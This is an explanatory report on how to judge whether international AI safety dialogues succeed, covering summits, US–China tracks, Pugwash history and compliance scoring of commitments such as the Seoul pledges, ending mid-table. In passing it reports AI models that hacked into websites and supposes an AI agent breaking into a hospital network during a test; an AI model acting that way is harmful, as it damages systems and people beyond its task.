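# How to Evaluate Whether Multilateral AI Safety Dialogues Succeed

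## What AI safety dialogues are and why they are hard to judge

An AI safety dialogue is a meeting or series of meetings where actors from several countries discuss how to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best ones in use. Governments, AI companies, scientists, international bodies and civil society groups take part. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, named three of these risks to the Security Council: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

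*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) uses the term "safety dialogues" for any event that brings together people from a range of countries to talk about AI safety. It came out on 31 October 2023, the day before a summit of governments on the subject opened at Bletchley Park in England. Three years later, there are many such meetings, and people who follow them disagree about whether they work, partly because they disagree about what would count as success.

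### Who meets, and in what form

Summits get the most attention. The series began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul, Paris and India. It has no formal framework, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes an "improvised sequence of summits" that relies heavily on the host country. Companies play an unusually large role in the series. At Seoul, sixteen developers signed their own safety commitments, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

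A smaller meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 gives an idea of who attends now. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty participants, in person and by video. They included the leaders of eight countries, the US Treasury secretary, UN and OECD representatives, executives of seven companies, and researchers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Developers who signed it promised, among other things, to inform the public about the known risks of their systems and to build in ways of shutting them down.

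UN meetings aim for broad participation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. In November the UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, written before the summit, explained that the hosts did not intend to negotiate formal rules there.

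Talks between the United States and China are bilateral rather than multilateral, but wider agreements depend on them. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel, reported by Tanner and colleagues, the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15%.

Government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities have their own forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finally, scientists hold dialogues that no government chairs. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have produced joint statements in Beijing and at Ditchley in England. According to ITU, such statements have informed later official negotiations. That would be policy transfer, in which an idea passes from an unofficial dialogue into a government's or company's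 decisions.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts. ITU counts academics, civil society leaders and former government officials as private experts. They can explore ideas that their governments cannot or will not discuss in public.

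All three kinds now exist between the United States and China:

- Track I: in September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, together with an incident channel, which is an agreed route by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives both governments' versions.
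- Track 1.5: on 25 August 2026 Chinese agencies and think tanks met US participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists AI on the agenda beside trade and political trust.
- Track II: the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security. Its participants can take up questions before governments have fully developed their positions, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

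The labels fit summits badly, because a company head who signs a declaration beside a president is neither an official nor quite a private expert. Velasco and colleagues also use "Track 1" and "Track 2" in a sense unrelated to the diplomatic one, which could confuse readers. They mean two streams that they want within the summit series, one on governing advanced AI and one on its public benefits.

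### The main dialogues, November 2023 to December 2026

ITU gives the dates of the early summits, and Tanner and colleagues give those for June and July 2026. The December entry is a plan mentioned in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Date | Event | Who meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Governments, companies, experts |
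| March 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing | Scientists |
| May 2024 | US–China talks on AI, Geneva | Officials (bilateral) |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Governments, companies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Governments, companies, civil society |
| February 2026 | AI summit, India | Governments, companies, civil society |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian | Leaders, with AI executives as guests |
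| 6–7 July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | All UN member states, companies, civil society |
| 17–20 July 2026 | World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, Shanghai | Governments, companies, researchers |
| 25 August 2026 | Third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, Beijing | Officials and private experts (bilateral) |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council high-level meeting on AI, New York | Council members, company heads, scientists |
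| Late September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | Leaders (bilateral) |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris meeting on AI safety and security | Leaders, companies, researchers |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Leaders (bilateral) |
| 23 November 2026 | Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown | UN, governments, companies, civil society |
| December 2026 (due) | G20 summit, Miami | Leaders; Trump and Xi expect to meet |

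### Output, outcome and impact

A dialogue's output is the written material it produces. Its outcome is how participants then change their behavior, and its impact is how much the risk changes. These can differ greatly. Suppose ten AI companies sign a one-line promise at a summit: "We will let outside experts test our most powerful models before we release them."

On the day of the signing, only the output exists. It consists of ten names and one sentence, which anyone can inspect. The sentence sets no minimum time for the tests and does not oblige a company to act on what the testers find.

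A year later, eight of the ten companies give outsiders access before each release. Suppose six of the eight were already doing this before the summit. Those six have kept their word without changing anything, so the summit's outcome is a change at two companies at most. Even those two might have given access without the summit, perhaps because a large customer insisted.

Now say that at one of the two companies the testers discover that a model will help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and the company fixes the fault. The risk to hospitals has probably fallen, by an amount that nobody can measure directly, because the evidence would be attacks that did not take place. It might also not have fallen at all. A firm that never signed could release an equally capable model a month later. (The chain can also start without a signed text. An engineer who goes home from an unofficial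 meeting with a better way of testing has changed her company's conduct, and there is no output to show for it.)

The Paris Call is a real case fairly close to this one. Developers who signed it promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. Tanner and colleagues note that a US government testing centre already had agreements on pre-release evaluation with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and with Microsoft from May 2026. For three of these four companies, the promise overlapped with something they had already agreed to do.

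### Why judgement is hard

There are too few cases for statistical analysis to be of much use. The main summit series has met four times, with a different host each time and a changing agenda. The French hosts of 2025, for instance, added the future of work and culture. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate to convene only once more, in New York in May 2027. Evaluators also cannot randomly assign countries to attend or stay home, so they have to reconstruct individual cases, much as historians do.

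Much of the talk in these dialogues is confidential. Many unofficial dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. In Tanner and colleagues' summary of one such discussion, several participants thought the UN's July meeting had gone fairly well and others found it abstract, but readers cannot tell who held which view or whether any of them had helped to organise the meeting. Official talks are hardly easier to observe. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries two accounts of what came out of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure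 that AI stays under human control. The accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's describes a specific agreement, and outsiders have no transcript to check it against.

There is also no comparison group. To credit a dialogue with a change, an evaluator needs a no-dialogue baseline, the best estimate of what would have happened without the dialogue. Frightening incidents make that estimate much harder, because the same incident can prompt governments to hold a summit and companies to turn to their security teams. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that the Bridgetown summit grew out of concern over AI models that had hacked into websites. He also said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. If companies now report incidents more quickly, fear of another hack may explain the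 change as well as any declaration does. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the Security Council in September to back rapid incident reporting, so his company's signature in November on a text with similar aims is weak evidence that the Paris meeting changed anyone's mind.

Participants decide for themselves whether to join AI safety dialogues. The first governments to sign the Paris Call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Neither the United States nor China was among them. If these six later have stricter rules than other countries, the Paris Call may have had little to do with it, because governments that already favour strict rules are probably the most willing to sign.

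The effects of a dialogue come late, and AI systems change in the meantime. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at Bridgetown the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about two or three times before the framework was due, and any effects of the framework would take longer to observe. The panel also warned that clear evidence on a risk may come too late to act on.

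Finally, hosts have an interest in announcing success. After the Paris meeting, Macron wrote, "We secured commitments from everyone on three priorities," as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But Japan, whose prime minister had joined by video, decided not to sign. Its chief cabinet secretary said that no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي*. Macron's sentence is perhaps defensible, since the Japanese prime minister promised closer cooperation on assessing risks and sharing information, but few readers would have guessed from it that a G7 government had declined to sign. Support grew afterwards. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories in a video message cited by dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges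 Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Hosts are not the only ones with a stake in these dialogues. Velasco and colleagues judged the first two summits successful largely because of declarations, company commitments and a scientific report, which are mostly outputs. Organisers of past summits took part in the workshop behind their memo. Brookings vouches for the usefulness of a dialogue it runs. Funders who study such talks also have a stake in them. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists $100,000 for a US–China AI dialogue organised by Brookings among the grants that the charity made or advised on. These stakes don't make the judgements wrong, but few judgements come from people without one.

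### Rival standards of success

Even with perfect records, observers would disagree, because they hold dialogues to different standards. Some want open channels, so a dialogue succeeds if rivals keep talking and come to understand each other better. Brookings attributes the survival of its dialogue to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Others want promises kept and count a signature only once conduct matches it, which is why the French safety group CeSIA objects, in Stanciuc's report, that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Guest and colleagues set organisers the goal of reducing risk, so that the world is safer than it would have been without the meeting. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, pressed for a fair say. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports her complaint at Bridgetown that small states often have no voice in rules that affect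 them. Sceptics require at least that dialogues do no harm, and IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* describes one way they could fail, by spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems.

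## Judging by understanding gained and channels kept open

People who judge dialogues by whether they keep channels open can count one as a success even if it produces no signed text. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker who worked at the Defense Department at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the department's leaders, who phoned their Chinese counterparts to tell them that no attack was coming.

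The dialogues produced no signed agreement, but if the story is right, they helped prevent a misjudgement between two nuclear powers. The link between the dialogues and the phone call rests on one anonymous interview, and American intelligence might have picked up the same fear without them. Still, a channel like this has to work only once to justify the cost of years of meetings. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000.

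AI could make such scares more common. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network during a badly designed test. This would look much like an attack to officials in Beijing. One who knew whom to ask, and had some reason to believe the answer, might learn within hours that it was an accident.

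A signed text can also hide a misunderstanding. Two governments could both promise to prevent "loss of control" over AI while one means systems that evade their operators and the other means systems that spread banned information. Experts who had argued about the term for two days would probably notice the difference.

### How unofficial talks could work, and what would show it

Founders Pledge describes seven theories of change (accounts of how an unofficial dialogue could reduce risk). It drew them from history, published research and interviews, and says it has only partly validated them. It does not settle which markers of success a funder should use, so an evaluator has to supply them.

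The most familiar theory is that dialogues reduce mistrust. States that cannot see each other's intentions tend to read defensive moves as hostile and respond in kind. After the United States renounced biological weapons, for example, Soviet officials had no doubt that American offensive work continued, according to the Soviet defector Ken Alibek, and the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. More contact between experts might have corrected the error. Contact can be informative even if nobody is candid, because each side sees whom the other sends, who defers to whom, and whether a delegation listens to its own safety scientists.

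More accurate predictions of how the other government will act would be a better sign that a dialogue is working than friendlier feelings. Participants could write down before a meeting how they expect the other government to respond to, say, a request for data on AI incidents, and do so again afterwards. If the second set of predictions turns out closer to events, they have learned something. The evidence that contact reduces prejudice is of limited use here. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 meta-analysis that found an average correlation of –0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for about 5% of the variation in prejudice. It declines to rely on this research, partly because prejudice may not drive disputes between states. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, points out that the French began to cooperate with Germany after the Second World War because they saw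 it as in their interest, and warmed to the Germans only decades later. Trust can also fall for good reasons, if a participant discovers that the other side is lying.

Dialogues can also solve problems that diplomats lack the time or expertise for, which Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy". During negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests, both sides needed a way to tell secret explosions from earthquakes, and Soviet participants disliked the American proposal to send inspectors. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, suggested "black box" seismic detectors instead. Two senior American officials credited them with a breakthrough. The two governments did not end up using the black boxes, but the idea got a deadlocked negotiation moving. The obvious sign of such help is a technical proposal that appears first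 in an unofficial paper and later in an official draft, but an evaluator who checked only the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty would miss this contribution.

Some participants later enter government and take what they learned with them. Evaluators can count how many people from a dialogue go on to negotiate, advise or write policy on the same subject. This count is easy to compile, but it can overstate the dialogue's effect because organisers deliberately invite people who are likely to become influential anyway.

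An unofficial dialogue can also carry on when a new president has no interest in talking to a rival, and officials who have just lost their jobs may join it. If the meetings continue through an election or a diplomatic quarrel, the channel has survived. It is harder to know whether the channel would carry an urgent message, but organisers could test this by having one side send a harmless query and both sides record how long it takes to reach a serving official.

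The other theories overlap with these. Dialogues can serve as crisis channels, as in 2020. They can support official talks, for instance by floating a proposal that a government does not want to make openly. They can also alert several governments at once to a neglected danger, which Founders Pledge considers its strongest theory. A sign of that would be an agenda item or budget line that officials themselves trace to a briefing by participants. Statistical evidence for all these theories is thin. Tobias Böhmelt's study of conflict mediation, which Founders Pledge cites, suggests that official talks combined with unofficial ones are about 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone. Founders Pledge gives this little weight because of selection effects. For example, unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts that are easier to settle.

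### What organisers can do

Signs like these can take years to appear, so in the meantime an evaluator can look at how organisers run a dialogue. Guest and colleagues wrote recommendations for unofficial meetings of mostly technical experts, including Americans and Chinese. They based these on three past cases (Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a recent series of workshops on AI ethics), handbooks on Track II, and their own experience.

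Much of Guest and colleagues' advice is about getting people to speak honestly. Facilitators should run the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, and put technical questions on the agenda, because these more often have answers people can work towards together. Participants should also know how little influence some of their counterparts have. Otherwise, when a company does something its own employee argued against at the meeting, the others may stop trusting the employee. They favour the Chatham House rule and suggest that organisers consider publishing a summary afterwards. If each side can see that experts on the other side are worried too, neither has to hold back on safety for fear of acting alone.

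A dialogue's funding source also affects its credibility. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics saw as biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend funders without strong ties to a party or known hawkish or dovish views on the countries involved. They also suggest inviting people from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. They have no general answer on whether to invite the same people each time, since newcomers widen the network and regulars build stronger relationships.

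These recommendations rest largely on analogy, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues. Following good practice is a reason to expect results, but it should not be counted as a result itself.

### How ideas reach governments

What participants learn has to reach somebody with power. Inclusive Peace (2023), an organisation that studies peace processes, breaks policy transfer down into what a dialogue transfers, who receives it and how it reaches them. Its framework draws partly on 24 interviews and three workshops with people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria. For an AI dialogue, these might be a definition of "serious incident", an adviser to a deputy minister, and a private briefing the week after the meeting. An organiser who cannot name all three probably has no transfer to report.

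Kaye thought that most of the literature on Track II overstated its effects, while many officials dismissed it because they saw no effect on policy. She describes a slower process, in which participants come to see a problem differently, adapt foreign ideas to local conditions, and eventually pass them to policymakers. In the Middle East and South Asia, the final step depended on personal connections, because neither region had a formal way of briefing governments on unofficial talks. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye (2007) later found South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective than Middle Eastern ones. She also noted that the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli talks had hindered the unofficial ones, which casts some doubt on the idea that unofficial channels keep working when official ones fail.

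In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Cuhadar (2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The initiatives influenced the process of negotiation more than its outcome. She observed one successful transfer to an outcome, when the initiative used its transfer strategies effectively, negotiators were open to outside information, and politicians were willing to act. Organisers control only the first of these. Cuhadar also found that transfer suffered when more people and ideas passed from the dialogues into the negotiations on one side than on the other. US–China dialogues may well have this problem, since Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government, on average, than Americans are to theirs.

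Peter Jones, a Track II specialist at the University of Ottawa, wants organisers to plan in advance how unofficial talks will reach government. In uOttawa's *Unofficial diplomacy*, he proposes including some officials, which makes the talks Track 1.5. This shortens the route to government, though participants may speak less freely with officials in the room.

### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-known claim of successful transfer concerns Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash helped persuade their government to accept such limits.

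The scientists' argument was counterintuitive, because missile defences sound harmless. But if one side can shoot down some incoming warheads, the other side's cheapest response is to build more of them, which speeds up the arms race. Defences also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a first strike destroys part of the enemy's arsenal and leaves the defences only a weakened retaliation to stop.

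| Step in the argument | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists come to oppose missile defence | They reached this view independently of Pugwash | Nothing important |
| They persuade Soviet scientists | Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after informal talks in 1964 thought that the talks had made him more sympathetic | Other Soviet participants changed their minds too |
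| Soviet scientists persuade their leaders | Scientists had personal and institutional ties to the leadership; in 1967 a dispute about missile defence within the Soviet delegation caught leaders' attention | Scientists used these ties to argue for limits |
| Leaders accept limits for this reason | The Soviet government gave the scientists' argument in public and in private messages to the Americans | Leaders believed the argument and would not have accepted limits without it |

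The case that scientists persuaded one another is fairly solid. Before 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss security policy with each other, and Pugwash led to the smaller meetings where much of the persuading took place.

The case that scientists then changed Soviet policy is weaker. Very little evidence survives of direct appeals to leaders, although given Soviet secrecy, little would survive even if scientists had made them. Leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials, and they may have repeated it to the Americans only because it was useful in negotiations. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had another motive for accepting limits on missile defence, because he wanted an arms control success. If his advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work, he gave up almost nothing by accepting limits. If they still had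 hopes for the technology, the scientists' argument was probably decisive. The available evidence does not settle which is true.

Even on the generous reading, Pugwash carried an existing idea to people who were nearly ready to accept it. There is no evidence that the two governments used the conferences to share their plans for missile defence. Evangelista also argues that Soviet centralisation helped, because a general secretary who backed an idea could overrule the military. Founders Pledge thinks something similar might hold in China but considers this very uncertain.

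Organisers of AI dialogues who cite Pugwash should remember that few alternatives existed in 1957. American and Chinese AI researchers can read each other's papers and choose among several dialogues, so one more meeting probably adds less than Pugwash did. Pugwash is also famous partly because it seems to have worked, which makes it a poor guide to the average dialogue, though a reasonable guide to what an unusually good one can do.

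### What two current dialogues can show

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) does well on survival. According to Xiao and colleagues, it began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, continuing through two changes of American president. At the thirteenth round, held in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared their understanding of "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They also worked through one scenario about threats from non-state groups and another about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

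CISS reports that the round improved mutual understanding, as a host would be expected to say. For more concrete evidence, outsiders could check whether official documents use definitions from the project's three reports on AI terminology. Founders Pledge credits the dialogue with a shared understanding of terms like "autonomy" but says only that this may influence official talks. On nuclear weapons, official talks have also influenced the dialogue. The Dubai participants built on the understanding President Joe Biden and Xi had reached in Lima a year earlier that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

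One possible case of transfer involves a proposal in the June 2026 report. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, proposed extending the principle of human control to other strategic systems and suggested that Track II dialogues begin discussing its scope. Five months later, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The order of events fits, but campaigners and diplomats have discussed human control over AI weapons for more than a decade, so the leaders could have got the idea from many other sources. A convincing case would need a memo, a record of a briefing, or an official who remembers where the proposal came from.

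The Singapore Consensus gives outsiders more to inspect. In May 2026, Singapore brought together scientists, AI companies and government institutes to update research priorities drawn up at a 2025 meeting. The new edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The 2025 edition covered research on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

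This is better evidence of shared understanding than a host's press release, since readers can see what the contributors agree on and what they changed. But it is weaker evidence that the meeting changed anyone's mind, because many contributors have worked on these problems for years and people who reject the whole agenda had little reason to come. If each participant ranked the priorities privately before and after the next meeting, organisers would know how much of the agreement was new.

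Bengio and colleagues describe their text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it would be unfair to fault it for not changing laws. Better signs of success would be shifts in research funding, or joint work by American and Chinese groups on problems from the list. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them, so better understanding among scientists would not have been enough in those cases.

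### If participants learn and policy stays the same

The main objection to this standard is that participants may learn a great deal and go home to governments and companies that carry on as before. Cuhadar found that the initiatives she studied influenced process more than outcomes, which lends the objection some support. Attendees may also be the people who least need persuading. A safety researcher who returns from Singapore with a better list of priorities may work for a company that plans to release its next model within weeks.

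Defenders can reply that a crisis channel, like insurance, is still worth having in a year without a crisis. They can add that understanding may not affect policy until politics changes. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation became more open to limits on missile defence in 1964, and the treaty came eight years later. An evaluator who looked at Pugwash in 1968 would have found some scientists who had changed their minds, but no agreement.

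This reply works well for channels, which organisers can test in quiet times by sending messages through them. It works less well for understanding, because if any insight might prove useful one day, no evidence could count against a dialogue. Founders Pledge itself does not recommend funding Track II dialogues that have no connection to policymaking.

A dialogue that produces no signed text or policy change can still pass, then, if it has a working route to decision-makers and its organisers said in advance what they expected to happen and by when. Funders have tried something similar. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund supported unofficial talks between Americans and Iranians, and a review written for it, *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)* (Slim, 2010), covered criteria for leaving a dialogue as well as for success. The organisers of an AI dialogue might agree, for instance, to change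 the participants or stop if no serving official on either side has asked for a briefing after three rounds.

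## Judging by promises made and kept

The best argument for calling a dialogue a success only if participants make specific promises and keep them is that anyone can check whether they did so by the deadline. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. When the deadline came on 10 February 2025, anyone could count the published frameworks, without relying on a host's account of the mood in the room or waiting for a crisis to find out whether a communication channel worked.

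This standard is also easier to apply. An evaluator checking compliance, meaning whether participants did what they promised, needs the text of the promise and some evidence of conduct, but no theory about who influenced whom. Evaluators can repeat the check every year under the same rules, so a government considering a more demanding promise can see how its partners treated the last one. People who weren't at the meeting, such as a journalist or a company's own engineer, can also quote the text back to the company, even if no court would enforce it.

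The usefulness of this test depends on what the participants promised. "We will cooperate closely on AI safety" is almost impossible to break, so a perfect record of keeping such promises would show very little about whether a dialogue succeeded. An evaluator should therefore assess how much each promise requires before assessing whether the participants kept it.

### How firm is the promise?

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions to describe how law-like an international agreement is. Obligation means participants are legally bound, so others can judge their behaviour under the rules and procedures of law. Precision means the rules define unambiguously what participants must, may or must not do. Delegation means participants have authorised third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and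 possibly make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be strong on one and weak on another. For simplicity, Abbott and colleagues also sort agreements into eight classes by marking each dimension high or low. Some of their examples:

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
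| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The G7 is in the lowest class, along with spheres of influence and the balance of power. Most texts from AI summits would probably belong there too.

The verbs and conditions in a text are a quick guide to how binding it is. An unconditional "shall" in a ratified treaty is the most binding. Promises with escape clauses come next. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Promises to "endeavour" or "seek to promote" something are weaker still, followed by recommendations and then by texts whose signatories state that they do not intend to be bound.

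Precision matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. A domestic legislature can ban "reckless" driving and leave the courts to work out what that means. International agreements seldom have a court behind them, so the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues think that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them. They also point out that vagueness is usually a deliberate choice by negotiators.

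A precise rule can still be easy to follow. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles an hour below normal. The vague instruction would slow them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all. For this reason they treat legalisation, stringency and compliance as separate things. A company could make a precise, legally binding promise to publish one page about safety every year and keep it without changing how it builds AI.

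They also don't think that harder law is always better. When governments disagree about the rules or guard their independence closely, a softer agreement may be the only one available, and it can harden later. The Vienna Convention bound its parties to little more than general statements about protecting the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. Someone grading the ozone talks in 1986, between the two agreements, could reasonably have called the promise weak but would have been wrong to conclude that the talks were making no progress.

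### How the G7 Research Group scores conduct

The longest-running attempt to score the promises of a summit series comes from the G7 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto that has published compliance reports every year since 1996. Its volunteer analysts pick about 20 commitments from each summit, collect public evidence of what each member did over the following year, and score each member on each commitment. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The group then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%.

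The latest scores cover the 2025 summit at Kananaskis in Canada. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the members an average of +0.61, or 80%, across 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. Both AI commitments in the sample scored higher, at +0.75, or 88%. One was to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI, where Japan and the United States complied only partly. The other was to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains, where Japan and the United Kingdom fell short. The previous year's report, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), gave +0.88, or 94%, for a promise to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work".

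None of these three promises is about reducing serious risks from advanced AI, so the scores are evidence that governments follow through on AI policy in general, but they reveal very little about safety. The group's longer record has the same limitation. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% with the AI commitments the group has assessed since 2018, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. He concludes that what leaders promise at summits, "their governments then do back home". But the 92% covers only four of the 57 AI commitments made between 2018 and 2024. One of the four was about retraining workers. Another, which scored 100%, was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" by sharing research results, a promise so vague that it is hard to see how a government could break it.

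The G7's AI promises have also moved away from safety. By Kirton's count, about 88% of the AI commitments that G7 leaders made in 2018 (21 of 24) dealt with risks, compared with about 17% in 2025.

### What an average hides

An invented example shows how much depends on the middle score. Suppose that 20 governments sign a promise to report serious AI incidents to each other within three days. A year later, 10 have complied fully. Another 6 have complied partly, perhaps by reporting some incidents late, and 4 have reported nothing. The mean is

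(10 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 4 × −1) ÷ 20 = 0.3

which converts to (0.3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65, or 65%.

A stricter evaluator might argue that an incident report that arrives after two weeks is useless, and score the 6 partial compliers as failures. The mean then falls to (10 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0, or 50%, and the percentage is just the share of signatories that complied fully. A lenient evaluator, working from the same record of what each government did as the other two, would count the partial compliers as successes and get 80%.

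Very different records can also produce the same number. If all 20 governments had passed a reporting law but none had yet sent a report, each would score 0 for work in progress, and the group would get 50%. It would also get 50% if 10 governments reported everything and 10 ignored the promise. The second group is probably more useful, since it produces some warnings. An average also gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States, which makes little sense when a few countries are home to most of the companies that build the most capable systems. Evaluators should therefore publish any average together with the counts and the names of the signatories that failed.

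### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test of this standard because they were made at a summit, concern severe risks, and include a deadline. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The host governments therefore obtained signatures from organizations in North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China.

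The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. The strongest clause is an agreed limit on what the companies will do. A company that cannot bring a model's risks below its thresholds commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

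| Promise | How an outsider can check it | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
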